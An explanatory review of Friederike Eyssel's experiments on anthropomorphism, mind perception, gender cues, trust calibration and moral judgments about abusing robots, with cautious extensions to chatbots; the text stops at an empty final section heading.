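# Friederike Eyssel's research and what it implies for trust in and moral judgment of AI agents

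## What did Eyssel find about when people see a machine as humanlike?

Friederike Eyssel is a social psychologist at Bielefeld University in Germany. Since about 2010 she has run experiments on when people see a robot as humanlike, when they believe it has a mind, and which human stereotypes, including those about gender, they apply to it. Her field is human–robot interaction (HRI), in which engineers and psychologists study how people respond to robots and work with them.

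The same questions arise for software, now that people talk to chatbots and assistants that have names, voices and conversational manners. Whether users attribute feelings or intentions to such a system may affect how far they rely on it, whom they blame when it goes wrong, and whether they think anyone owes it moral consideration. Eyssel's experiments mostly concern the attribution itself rather than these effects. They measure people's impressions of robots, often first impressions, so they are only indirect evidence about how someone sees a chatbot they have used every day for a year.

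Eyssel came to robots from research on dehumanization, the denial of essentially human traits to other people. On her staff page, Bielefeld University's *Prof.'in Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*, she traces that interest to her postdoctoral years and a graduate school on "group-focused enmity". At the same time, she was studying the reverse, how people attribute humanlike traits to things that are not human. She later became assistant professor of gender and emotion at Bielefeld's center for cognitive interaction technology, and since 2015 she has been professor of applied social psychology and gender research. Whether people see another person as fully human depends partly on who is judging and on which group the other person belongs to. Several of her experiments build on this background by testing whether the same is true of machines.

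### Humanlike design, anthropomorphism and mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to something that is not human. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo defined it in roughly those terms in *On seeing human* (2007), the paper on which most of Eyssel's early robot work builds. Anthropomorphism is something people do, and readers can easily confuse it with humanlike design, such as giving a robot eyes, a voice or a first name. *Humanizing social robots* (2019) also distinguishes the humanlike form that designers create from anthropomorphism, which results from a cognitive process. Each can occur without the other. People swear at printers, which have no human features, and a visitor can admire a lifelike android without supposing that it feels anything. Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize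 Robots*, complain that research on human-robot interaction often fails to separate the design from the response.

Mind perception is the narrower judgment that something has a mind. Psychologists commonly split it into two dimensions. Agency covers planning and acting, and capacities such as memory, thought, self-control and communication. Experience covers feeling and sensing, as in pain, fear or pleasure. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2024), in *Mind-Reading Machines*, review evidence that experience is especially central to people's idea of a human mind, and that people grant machines agency more readily than experience. They also cite a 2012 study by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, whose participants found machines with experience far more uncanny than machines with agency. So "humanlike" can refer to quite different judgments. Someone may think a chatbot plans well but feels nothing, and a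 single overall score would blur the two.

### Three reasons to see a human in a machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo wanted to explain why people anthropomorphize on some occasions and not on others. They proposed three determinants:

- **Knowledge of humans** ("elicited agent knowledge"). People know a great deal about humans and much less about robots. When some feature of a robot brings the knowledge about humans to mind, people use it to fill the gaps.
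- **The need to predict** ("effectance motivation"). People want to understand and anticipate what is going on around them, and reading intentions into a thing is one way to guess what it will do next.
- **The need for company** ("sociality motivation"). People who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere.

The first of these starts from the machine's features. The other two are motives in the person looking at it, so the same robot should seem more human to some people than to others, and more human at some times than at others. Eyssel tested all three on robots. Much of this early work used Flobi, a robot head with a cartoonlike face whose design she described with Frank Hegel and Britta Wrede in 2010.

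Eyssel studied the role of people's knowledge about humans by varying a robot's voice. In *'If you sound like me, you must be more human'* (2012), Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues gave a robot a male or female voice that was either humanlike or audibly synthetic. Participants then rated how acceptable they found the robot, how close they felt to it and how humanlike it seemed. They judged a robot whose voice matched their own gender more positively and felt closer to it. They also anthropomorphized it more, but only when the voice was humanlike. In a longer paper from the same year, *Activating elicited agent knowledge*, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues presented the voice as a way of making knowledge about humans more or less accessible. They again found that the voice's effects were clearest when they considered the participant's gender.

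The effect depended on the match between robot and listener, which is more specific than the theory strictly needs. If a humanlike voice only called up knowledge about people in general, we would expect it to make the robot seem more human to everybody. Eyssel and colleagues suggested that people project themselves onto a robot that resembles them. This fits the theory, since the human mind people know best is their own, but it leaves some doubt about what the ratings captured. When Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) summarized the finding nine years later in *Pay Them No Mind*, they wrote that participants rated the same-gender robot as more "like them", which a person could do without thinking that the robot has a mind.

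Synthetic speech has improved greatly since 2012, and today's voice assistants sound much more like the experiment's humanlike voice than its robotic one. If the result also applies to software, the match between a user and a voice now matters in ordinary use. The experiment used robots, so it cannot confirm this.

At the 2011 HRI conference, Eyssel and her colleagues reported an experiment on how the need to predict a robot's behavior affects anthropomorphism. They varied whether participants expected to interact with a robot and whether its behavior was described as highly predictable or hardly predictable. People who expected to interact with the unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more. The reasoning draws on effectance, which Waytz describes in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* as the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by controlling, predicting and understanding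 them. Someone about to meet a robot has a reason to work out what it will do, while someone who will never meet it has little. If the robot's behavior shows no pattern, treating it as a creature with intentions at least gives the person a guess. Keijsers and colleagues cite further work in which people perceived more mind in an unpredictable robot than in a predictable one.

The same participants also accepted the unpredictable robot more, even though erratic behavior might be expected to put people off. This was probably because they had not yet met the robot or seen it fail. That limits how far the result applies to language models, whose answers vary and whose failures are hard to foresee. By the logic of effectance, that variability could strengthen a user's impression of a mind behind the text, but it's unclear whether it would also make the system more welcome after a few bad answers.

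Researchers have also tested the need for company by studying loneliness, where the evidence goes back further but is less consistent. Keijsers and colleagues recount earlier findings that lonelier people saw more mind in a robot, and that inducing loneliness led people to attribute more mind to a wide range of other nonhuman things. In a short 2013 conference paper, Eyssel and Natalia Reich tested the idea with a social robot, and lonely participants again anthropomorphized it more. A later replication with 178 people reproduced the general link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Reminding participants of a close, supportive relationship weakened their tendency to anthropomorphize, as one would expect if the need for company were causing it.

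Other results do not fit. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) reports that lonely people have seen human attributes in things such as animals, technical gadgets and robotic heads, but describes the evidence as inconsistent. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, reports on three studies in China that found the opposite pattern: people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see human traits in robots. Perhaps feeling connected keeps other people in mind and so makes knowledge about humans more accessible, in which case the first factor would counteract the third. That explanation would preserve the theory but weaken it, because a theory that can accommodate both loneliness and its opposite predicts neither very firmly. Of the three factors, this one would be the least safe basis for a claim about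 who grows attached to a chatbot.

### The same robot under another name

Eyssel found evidence that how human a machine seems depends on more than how human it looks. Her best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which the robot's appearance did not vary.

Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, describes the set-up. Seventy-eight German students volunteered, believing they would help improve a prototype of a social robot. They all saw identical pictures, but half read that the robot was called Armin, a typical German name, and was developed in Germany. The other half read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from Turkey; Turks are the largest minority group in Germany. The students then rated how humanlike the robot was, including how much mind and warmth they saw in it, how close they felt to it, whether they wanted contact with it and what they thought of its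 design. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, predicted and found a bias toward the in-group robot. The students judged the German robot more favorably and anthropomorphized it more.

This experiment connects Eyssel's two research interests. People tend to see members of other groups as somewhat less human, and these students did something similar to a machine based only on a name and a country. The experiment does not separate the effect of the name from that of the country. It also had only two versions and no neutral robot for comparison, so it cannot show whether the German label made the robot seem more human or the Turkish label made it seem less human, which would be more troubling to a dehumanization researcher.

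In *To Err Is Human(-like)* (2013), Maha Salem, Eyssel and colleagues had participants take instructions from a humanoid robot in a household task. The robot either only spoke, spoke with matching hand and arm gestures, or spoke with gestures that did not always match its words. Participants anthropomorphized and liked the robot most when some of its gestures did not match, even though they did worse at the task. This may be another form of the 2011 result, with the mismatch making the robot less predictable and so more in need of interpretation. Or small slips may seem human because humans make them.

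It is uncertain how much a label like "Armin" matters outside the laboratory. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), HRI researchers varied both a robot's behavior and its "frame", the description that people received of it. These influenced how much mind people saw in the robot in virtual settings, but not in a real-world experiment. The researchers concluded that the difference between virtual and real encounters was the main reason for the failed replication. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's students saw only pictures, so a robot in the room might have weakened their bias. The screen-based results may be more relevant to software such as chatbots, which have no physical presence, although looking at a still picture is very different from having a conversation.

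### The quick impression and the considered answer

Nearly all of these findings rest on questionnaires, which give people time to think. Most adults know the sensible answer when asked outright whether a robot has feelings, but they may still act as if it does. For instance, people tend to be polite to robots, and some have tried to protect them from harm.

One explanation is that mind perception happens in two stages. Keijsers and colleagues describe a quick, automatic first process in which a face, a voice or a display of emotion leads people to class a thing as humanlike before they have reflected on it. A second, slower process can then correct that impression. It takes effort, motivation and working memory, so it should fail more often when people are busy or distracted, and in experiments mental load did increase how much mind people perceived. The two processes lead to more or less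 the same answer about a dog, but people know that a robot is insentient even while its cues suggest otherwise. Bhatti and Robert similarly distinguish "mindless" from "mindful" anthropomorphism and want researchers to measure each separately.

In *Model of Dual Anthropomorphism* (2018), Jakub Złotowski, Eyssel and colleagues had participants play the quiz game *Jeopardy!* with Robovie R2, a humanoid robot. They varied how emotional the robot was and how motivated participants were to think carefully about it. Afterwards they measured explicit anthropomorphism with questionnaires and implicit anthropomorphism with a priming task, which detects associations without asking people to report them. They also measured how far participants treated the robot as a social actor, as in the "media equation", Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's thesis that people treat computers and other media much as they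 treat people.

How socially people treated the robot correlated with the implicit measure but not with the explicit one. If that is right, asking users whether they believe a machine has a mind is a poor way to predict how they will treat it. But a correlation does not establish that the automatic impression causes the social behavior, and an association found in a priming task does not amount to a belief.

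Brain imaging offers some support for two separate processes. Keijsers and colleagues discuss a study by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues in which participants watched a human, a robot and a cardboard box being mistreated. In questionnaires, participants reported as much empathy for the robot as for the human, but their brain scans showed a stronger response to the human in the right putamen, an area that researchers have linked to empathy and distress. Their considered answers were thus more generous to the robot than their brain responses were. The two-stage account would predict the opposite if reflection mainly leads people to abandon a first impression.

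Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, likewise found no significant relation between implicit and explicit mind attribution. She inferred implicit attribution from how people interpreted a robot's behavior and measured explicit attribution by asking whether the agent had a mind, yes or no. Keijsers and colleagues point out that the agents included a human, so participants who used the human as their benchmark may have answered "no" for every robot, even if they saw a little mind in some of them.

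## Do humanlike and gendered features make people trust a machine too much?

How humanlike a machine seems matters most when it changes what people do with the machine's advice. Whether people trust the machine too much depends on how well it performs. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is at the task, and overtrust means trusting or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda on the subject, uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of overtrust as poor calibration between a system's capabilities and a person's trust.

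Suppose a system answers 200 questions and gets 70% of them right, while its user follows 95% of its answers. If the user cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones, the numbers work out like this:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows it | 133 | 57 | 190 |
| User rejects it | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The user acts on 57 wrong answers. Even if all ten answers the user rejects were wrong, the user would still act on 50 wrong ones. How much harm this does depends on how well the user would do alone. Someone who would get 90% right unaided ends up with about 142 correct decisions instead of 180. But the system greatly improves the results of someone who would get only half right unaided, so it is sensible for that person to rely on it heavily. Both would still be wrong to believe that the system is right 95% of the time and to stop checking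 its answers for that reason.

To detect overtrust, a researcher has to compare users' trust ratings with the system's reliability. A rating of six out of seven may be well calibrated if the system is nearly always right, but too high if it is right 70% of the time.

Ratings can also differ from behavior. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, distinguish perceived trust, which people report, from reliance, which is whether they use what the machine tells them. They describe a simulated evacuation in which a robot first led participants through a building by a roundabout route. Participants could say afterwards that the robot was a poor guide, but most still followed it in the simulated emergency.

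Psychologists also distinguish cognitive trust, which comes from judging something to be competent and reliable, from affective trust, which comes from warmth or emotional closeness. Only cognitive trust has an obvious standard of accuracy, because we can check whether a robot is as competent as its user thinks.

### Gender cues

A gender cue is a feature, such as hair length, body shape, voice or name, that leads people to see a machine as male or female. In *(S)he's got the look* (2012), Eyssel and Frank Hegel varied the length of a robot's hair. According to *Keep an Eye on the Task!* (Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues, 2014), this was enough for people to associate the male-looking version with stereotypically male traits such as competence, and the female-looking version with stereotypically female traits such as warmth. People also thought the male-looking version suited stereotypically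 male work and the female-looking version suited stereotypically female work.

Cognitive trust rests roughly on competence, and affective trust on warmth, so the stereotypes suggest that a male-looking robot should get more cognitive trust and a female-looking one more affective trust. When Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2017) varied a robot's body shape in *Shape it*, the female shape drew more affective trust, as predicted, but the male shape did not raise cognitive trust.

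*The (fe)male robot* (Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse, 2019), their later journal study, departed further from the prediction. It varied the waist-to-hip ratio and shoulder width of a robot's torso. Participants saw the female-shaped robot as more communal, meaning warm and oriented toward others, and preferred it for stereotypically female tasks. They also placed more trust of both kinds in it. The researchers had not expected participants to judge the two robots equally suitable for stereotypically male tasks and equally agentic, meaning assertive and capable of action. Greater perceived agency therefore cannot explain the extra cognitive trust. People who like a robot may rate it higher on everything, including competence.

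The width of a robot's shoulders does not show how reliable it is. If people trust two equally reliable robots differently because of their shape, they must be trusting at least one of them too much or too little. But the experiment cannot show which one, and people may have trusted the male-shaped robot too little. Participants were also giving first impressions of robots that had not yet done anything for them, so there was no record of performance to compare their trust against.

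Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues seated 73 participants, mostly students, one at a time at a touch-screen table opposite NAO, a small humanoid robot. Some met it as NERO, with a low voice, and others as NERA, with a higher one. The robot told them where to put 15 items, which were either tools for a toolbox or sewing supplies for a sewing box. Six of its instructions were optimal, six were workable but separated an item from others of its kind, and three were wrong because the compartment was too small for the item.

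The robot's gender made no significant difference to how many errors people made, how often they followed its usable instructions, how competent they thought it was, or whether they would accept its help again. The task mattered more. People made about 3 errors in 15 trials with the sewing box and 1.8 with the toolbox, partly because, as the researchers note, they followed more of the robot's wrong instructions in the sewing task. But those who had done the sewing task were less willing to accept the robot's help in future (3.69 on a seven-point scale, against 5.09 after the toolbox task), rated it as less humanlike, and saw less mind in it.

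The people who anthropomorphized the robot less made more of the errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a mind in a robot made people follow it uncritically. But the study is too small to be strong evidence. Each combination of task, robot gender and participant gender had only eight to ten people, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only effects of at least medium size. They could easily have missed a small effect of the robot's gender.

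Women also chose their own placement more often than men did when the robot's instruction was usable, an average of 0.48 times per trial compared with 0.32 for men. The researchers suggest that women may have trusted the robot less or been less willing to cooperate with it, but they did not test either explanation.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a test of overtrust. Neither these experiments nor her group's later work on customization and ownership compared how much people trusted a robot with how reliable it was. In the sorting task, the researchers knew exactly how often the robot was wrong, but they did not ask participants how much they trusted it, and its error rate was the same for everyone. Participants could also check the robot against the compartments in front of them, whereas a user who asks a system for a fact they do not know cannot check the answer this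 way.

A larger and more recent experiment also found no effect of gender on trust. Grassini and Guidi (2026), working with Oronzo Parlangeli, analyzed answers from 314 people recruited online. Each person saw an AI-generated picture of a masculine or a feminine robot. The picture came with a description of a stereotypically masculine personality ("decisive", "self-confident") or a stereotypically feminine one ("gentle", "kind"), or with no description. Participants answered three questions about whether they would trust the robot, like to interact with it and accept its help. Neither the robot's gender nor its personality affected the combined score.

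The robot's gender still affected how suitable people thought it was for stereotypically masculine tasks such as repairing a bike, with the masculine robot scoring 4.78 out of seven and the feminine one 4.29. For stereotypically feminine tasks such as caring for a child, the two robots scored the same. This conflicts with earlier findings that people prefer feminine robots for feminine tasks. Grassini and Guidi suggest that their robots may not have looked human enough to produce that effect. They also point out that their feminine tasks involved relationships while the masculine ones were mostly mechanical, so the two sets of tasks differed in more than gender.

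Participants rated the robot as more humanlike when its looks and personality matched, for instance a feminine robot with a feminine personality, but they did not trust it more. The differences were small, and all the ratings were low, between 2 and 2.5 on a five-point scale. Participants' general attitude toward AI predicted whether they would accept the robot much better than this match did.

The gender experiments are stronger evidence about stereotypes than about trust. Gender cues can change which traits and jobs people assign to a robot. Bernotat and colleagues found that they can also change trust, but Grassini and Guidi did not find this. The studies used different robots and questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Grassini and Guidi's score also combined trust with liking and acceptance, which could hide an effect on one kind of trust alone.

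### Customizing, owning and confiding

Eyssel's group has also studied how a user's relationship with a robot affects trust. In a 2022 experiment, Dimitri Lacroix, Ricarda Wullenkord and Eyssel had participants customize a robot a lot, a little or not at all. Those who customized it felt more psychological ownership, the sense that something is "mine", and trusted it more. A statistical analysis suggested that ownership explained the higher trust. The researchers had also predicted that people who customized a robot more would anthropomorphize it less, so they did not expect customization to raise trust by making the robot seem more human. In 2023 the group studied whether the time people spend customizing a robot matters.

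Ownership looked less important when the group tried to produce it directly. *Off My Chest with My Robot?* (Lacroix, Landwehr and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment, asked some participants to imagine owning a robot and others to imagine a walk in nature. Imagined ownership affected how likeable the robot seemed. It had no effect on trust, anthropomorphism or how much people would reveal about themselves to the robot. Imagining ownership may be too weak a substitute for having shaped a robot. But the 2022 analysis only showed that ownership and trust rose together among people who had customized a robot. Something else about customizing could have raised both, such as learning about the robot or gaining some control over it.

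Customizing a robot doesn't necessarily improve its advice, so people who trust a robot more after customizing it could be trusting it too much. Other researchers found that people felt more ownership of a customized robot but complied with it no more than with an uncustomized one. This is some reason to doubt that higher trust ratings after customization lead people to rely on the robot more.

Self-disclosure involves a different kind of risk, because someone who tells a robot a secret is trusting it, or the company behind it, to keep the information safe. A 2023 article by Julia Stapels and colleagues, which Bielefeld University lists among Eyssel's publications, examines how a robot's privacy settings affect people's attitudes and their willingness to disclose. Angelika Penner and Eyssel (2022) report that loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to confide in robots,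 as the need for company in the three-factor theory would suggest. A robot that gives excellent advice may still protect data poorly, and a single question about whether people "trust" a robot does not distinguish trust in its advice from trust in its data protection.

### What trust questionnaires miss

Neutral ratings can also mask ambivalence toward robots, as Stapels and Eyssel showed in *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (2021). On a bipolar scale, such as one from "bad" to "good", someone who marks the midpoint may not care about robots at all, or may find them both very appealing and very worrying. These two people get the same score but might behave quite differently. The ambivalent person could rely heavily on a robot one day and refuse its help the next, even though their rating suggested steady, moderate trust.

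Some trust questions may also not make sense when asked about a machine. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, found that people judged several items on trust questionnaires not applicable to robots. If a questionnaire has no "not applicable" option, people will rate those items anyway, and their ratings will be included in the average.

In a short 2024 workshop paper, *Measuring trust in HRI*, Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel reviewed the two usual approaches, which are asking people how much they trust a robot and observing behavior that indicates trust. They found limitations in the available measures and called for researchers to develop and validate new ones. The limitations also apply to earlier findings from Eyssel's group. When one of its experiments shows that a body shape or a customization option raised trust, it shows that people gave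 higher ratings on a scale. It remains open how far those ratings predict whether people will rely on the robot.

### Does seeming human earn trust?

Makers often give robots faces, limbs and humanlike movements because they believe familiar social cues make a machine easier to deal with. Such cues could also lead people to trust the machine more, perhaps too much. Three robot studies published in 2026 tested parts of this reasoning, and none found a simple effect of humanlikeness on trust.

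In *Fostering trust in human-robot interaction via perspective-taking and anthropomorphism*, Wittmann, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a humanlike design clearly increased emotional distrust of a cobot, a robot built to work alongside people, but did not significantly affect cognitive trust. Their explanation is that people who see a cobot as humanlike also start to suspect it of bad intentions. In the study, 155 people played an industrial simulation game with a cobot. The researchers varied whether it looked humanlike and whether participants took its perspective, which here meant exploring its inner workings. Taking its perspective raised cognitive trust and left emotional distrust unchanged.

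For calibrating trust, the perspective-taking result is more encouraging, because knowing how a machine works is at least a relevant reason to trust it. But the result may not carry over to other settings. Wullenkord and Eyssel reported in 2022 that perspective-taking backfired when they used it to improve people's attitudes toward robots. The game also took place in an industrial context, where people may want a tool more than a partner, so a companion robot with the same face might be more welcome.

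Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, studied suspicion more directly. "Phantom costs" are the hidden motives or dangers that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. The 664 participants read about being offered a free parking spot, in some versions with an extra $10 for taking it. A picture showed that the offer came from either the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro or one of five robots, which ranged from the simple Jibo to Geminoid, an android copy of Ishiguro. The $10 made people more suspicious and less likely to park there. Across both versions of the offer, they were most suspicious of the human, next of Geminoid and least of the four more mechanical-looking robots.

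The questionnaire results seem to point the other way. Participants who gave the agent a higher overall anthropomorphism score suspected it less. The contradiction comes largely from the scale, which combines four sets of ratings that had different effects. Suspicion was lower when participants saw the agent as sociable or intentional, and higher when they saw it as creepy or, to a lesser extent, alive. Geminoid, the most human-looking robot, got the lowest overall score because people found it disturbing and unsociable. One of the sociability items was "trustworthy", so part of the link between a high score and low suspicion is built into the measure. Participants also rated the agent after reading its offer, so their suspicion may have lowered the ratings.

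Merwin and colleagues' study is the most useful of the three on overtrust, because they controlled the machine's reliability and measured people's behavior. Each of their 106 participants, mostly young women at an American university, watched videos of a human hand, a humanlike robot hand or a three-fingered gripper. The hand pointed at one of two boxes, and a few seconds later a toy appeared from one of them. The pointing was right half the time, which is no better than chance, so a viewer with calibrated trust would have ignored it.

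Eye tracking showed that, while waiting for the toy, participants who had seen the human hand or the humanlike robot hand looked longer at the box it had pointed to. For the robot hand, the averages were about 359 milliseconds on that box and 209 on the other. The gripper produced no significant difference. The humanlike design therefore seems to have led people to use worthless information, which is a minor case of overreliance because looking at the wrong box did no harm. However, the gripper had no separate index finger and had to point with its whole hand, so people may simply have found its gesture harder to read.

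This effect did not appear in the questionnaires. People's stated trust in the hand was unrelated to how far their eyes followed its pointing. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how likable and intelligent they found it. Once the researchers took those judgments into account, perceived humanlikeness did not predict trust. Humanlikeness could still affect trust indirectly by making a robot seem more likable or intelligent, and an analysis that holds both constant would hide this. But participants rated the five-fingered robot hand as no more humanlike than the gripper, even though they followed the hand's pointing and not the gripper's.

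## Does seeing a mind in a machine change how people treat or blame it?

Someone who sees a mind in a machine might think it wrong to hurt the machine, and might also blame it when something goes wrong. These are separate judgments. The first is about moral status, which a thing has if others owe it moral consideration for its own sake. The second is responsibility attribution, which means deciding who or what to blame or credit for an outcome. A newborn baby has moral status, but it makes no sense to blame one, and people blame a company for polluting a river without supposing that it can suffer.

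Psychologists usually link moral status to perceived experience, because something that feels pain or fear has an interest in not being hurt. They link responsibility to perceived agency, because blame normally assumes that the culprit could have foreseen the outcome and chosen otherwise. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, describe an early test by Heather Gray and colleagues, who asked people which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. People tended to pick the one they saw as having more agency.

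*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* applies the same division to language models. People generally see moderate agency but very little experience in systems such as ChatGPT, so they should be more willing to blame a chatbot than to protect it.

### Condemning abuse of a robot

Eyssel's work bears mostly on moral status. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues tested whether people object more to robot abuse when they are told that the robot has a mind. In the first of two experiments, 193 people read an online introduction to a robot and then a short account of someone mistreating it. The introduction either described the robot as having a personality and feelings or explained that its programming only made it appear to have them. In the account, the person either tampered with the robot's energy supply, insulted it, refused to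 share a reward with it, or switched it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode.

Participants who read that the robot could think and feel condemned the mistreatment more, with an average of 3.27 on a seven-point scale against 2.96. This small effect accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. The introduction also came close to revealing the expected answer, because participants read there that the robot would get upset when mistreated, shortly before they judged whether mistreating it was acceptable.

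Reading that the robot had a mind seems to have weakened people's disbelief, but it probably didn't convince many participants. The researchers later tested longer versions of the two introductions on 51 other people. Those who read that the robot had a mind rated its mental capacities at only 2.64 out of five, compared with 1.90 in the other group.

Random assignment also failed to make the six groups in this experiment similar in age and gender. The researchers had not recorded either for the first 66 participants. Among the rest, the average age was 50 in one group and between 39 and 41 in the others, and the share of men ranged from 22% to 76%. Neither age nor gender significantly predicted condemnation, so the researchers did not consider the imbalance a problem. But gender came fairly close to significance (p = .07), and with a third of the records missing, they could not adjust for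 it without losing much statistical power.

The same experiment tested whether a robot's behavior could suggest a mind without anyone stating that it had one, as the dual-process account of mind perception would predict. When mistreated, the robot either did not respond, protested in neutral terms, or protested emotionally. The overall effect of its response was barely significant (p = .049), and no two groups differed significantly in direct comparisons. Judging by the averages, either kind of protest may have raised condemnation. A protest may have made the robot seem aware of what was happening, or participants may simply have disapproved of someone ignoring a request. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they did not measure how much mind participants saw in the robot.

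### Condemning abuse but choosing an insult

In the second experiment, 67 people spent ten minutes in the laboratory with Vector, a hand-sized robot that drives around, chirps and makes expressions with its eyes. They tried out commands and actions, some of which made it react badly, such as calling it a bad robot or shaking it upside down. As in the first experiment, people who had read that Vector could think and feel condemned mistreatment more, scoring 3.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for the other group. The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The two groups did not differ significantly in age or gender.

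The researchers also tested whether people would humiliate the robot themselves. Each participant chose one of four reviews of Vector for the laboratory to display beside the robot at an open day. The reviews came in two pairs. Pilot raters had found the reviews in each pair about equally positive and useful, but one more condescending than the other. One of the condescending reviews called Vector "just a silly little robot". The researchers counted choosing a condescending review over a similarly useful one as humiliating the robot.

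People who had read that Vector had a mind were no less likely to choose a condescending review. This is weak evidence that beliefs about a robot's mind don't affect behavior, because an experiment with 67 people and a yes-or-no outcome can easily miss a moderate effect. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure was subtle, and they could not establish that participants meant to humiliate the robot. The condescending review in one pair called Vector "adorable" and scored 3.15 on a five-point scale where five meant not condescending at all, so someone could have chosen it out of fondness.

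That might explain the strange finding that participants who condemned mistreatment more were also more likely to have chosen a condescending review. Each extra point of condemnation roughly tripled the odds, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 7.73). If many of these people chose the "adorable" review, they may have liked Vector and objected to its abuse for the same reason. Alternatively, because participants chose the review before they rated the mistreatment, some may have felt that they had belittled the robot and compensated by condemning abuse more strongly. The researchers had not planned to look for this result, and it comes from one small sample, so neither explanation deserves much weight until the result is replicated.

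Keijsers and colleagues suggest that people may think a robot should be protected from some wrongs but not others, much as they do with pets. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) describes interviews with 15-year-olds who had met a humanoid robot. Just over half thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or crushing it, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it.

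Bartneck and Keijsers found a similar split in their own experiment. The 127 participants watched clips of people abusing either a human actor or a computer-generated robot that reproduced the actor's movements, and rated the abuse about equally unacceptable in both cases. In two final clips the victim fought back, which participants found less acceptable from the robot (2.99 on a seven-point scale) than from the human (3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people want robots protected from harm but don't think robots have a right to defend themselves. Each participant saw only one kind of victim, so none had to weigh a robot against a person. Participants may also have been judging the bullies' character, which would make the abuse look bad whatever the victim could feel.

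### When a humanlike machine gets worse treatment

Keijsers and colleagues point out that seeing a mind in a robot might protect it, but could also invite people to bully it. Bullying is an attempt to hurt or humiliate, and there is little point in trying to humiliate something that can't feel humiliated.

In *What's to bullying a bot*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) analyzed 283 conversations between users and the chatbot Cleverbot. Users made more verbally aggressive and more sexual comments when Cleverbot behaved in a more humanlike way. The study has the advantage of recording what people typed, while most of the robot experiments recorded what people said they found acceptable.

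The Cleverbot study cannot show that humanlike replies caused the abuse, because the researchers did not control how humanlike the chatbot was. A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user writes, so aggressive or flirtatious messages could have drawn more humanlike replies. A third factor could also have caused both. For example, users who wanted to find out whether they were talking to a person may have written livelier messages and also tried to provoke a reaction. Other research on service chatbots has found that users who saw a chatbot as more human were more directly frustrated by its errors but less likely to use highly offensive words.

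Eyssel also worked on a 2019 experiment that measured aggression by having people punish a robot. NAO, the small humanoid from the sorting task, guessed the emotions shown on faces. After each wrong guess, participants set its energy supply anywhere from 0 to 100, and a low setting dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. Online, 143 participants saw a virtual NAO, while 74 others sat with a real one. Some participants first watched a video that ended with warnings about robots. Some played a teacher who decided the correct answer, while others played an assistant who had to accept the answer shown on a card or screen.

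People generally punished the physical robot less harshly than the virtual one, but the link between mind perception and punishment depended on their role and whether they had seen the warnings. Among assistants who had not seen the warnings, those who saw more mind in the robot punished it less harshly, with an estimated difference of about 40 points of energy between the lowest and highest possible mind ratings. Among assistants who had seen the warnings, those who saw more mind punished it more harshly, by about 28 points across the same range. For teachers, the mind they saw in the robot made little difference.

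Perhaps people think a thinking robot deserves kindness until they begin to see robots as rivals, and then treat its intelligence as a reason to keep it down. But participants' questionnaire answers gave no sign that the warnings had made them feel more threatened, so it is unclear what the video changed. The participants also rated the robot's mind after punishing it. People tend to see less mind in human victims they harm, so some participants may have seen less mind in the robot because they had punished it.

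### Does moral status depend on how people see a machine?

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that an agent's moral status should depend mainly on how people perceive it rather than on what it is. Whether it is wrong to kick a robot would then depend on whether the person kicking it sees it as capable of pain or humiliation. Keijsers and colleagues say their results corroborate this view, because people judged the same behavior toward the same robot differently depending on what they believed it could do.

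The results show that people's moral judgments shift with their beliefs about a robot's mind, but this does not support Coeckelbergh and Gunkel over philosophers who base moral status on what a thing can actually feel. Someone who thinks that only real feelings matter will also object more to abusing a robot after reading that it has feelings, and will drop the objection on learning that the description was false.

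What people accept also does not determine what anyone owes the machine. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* argues that how people experience a system is no evidence about whether it is sentient. *Rethinking personhood and agency* likewise distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute. In the Vector experiment, a few paragraphs of text changed how strongly people condemned abuse, but the robot was the same for everyone. If its moral status depended on their beliefs, its manufacturer could change what we owe it by rewriting the product description.

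Eyssel's earlier field, dehumanization, raises a more serious difficulty for the view that moral status depends on how others perceive someone. People who deny full human feelings to members of another group are making a moral mistake, and the view makes it hard to explain why. A defender could reply that there is no agreed test for feelings in machines, so people's relationships with them are all we have to go on. That may justify some caution in how we treat machines, but it does not make popular opinion correct. The reply is also less plausible when applied to people, whose capacity to suffer is not seriously in doubt.

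### Blame for a machine's errors

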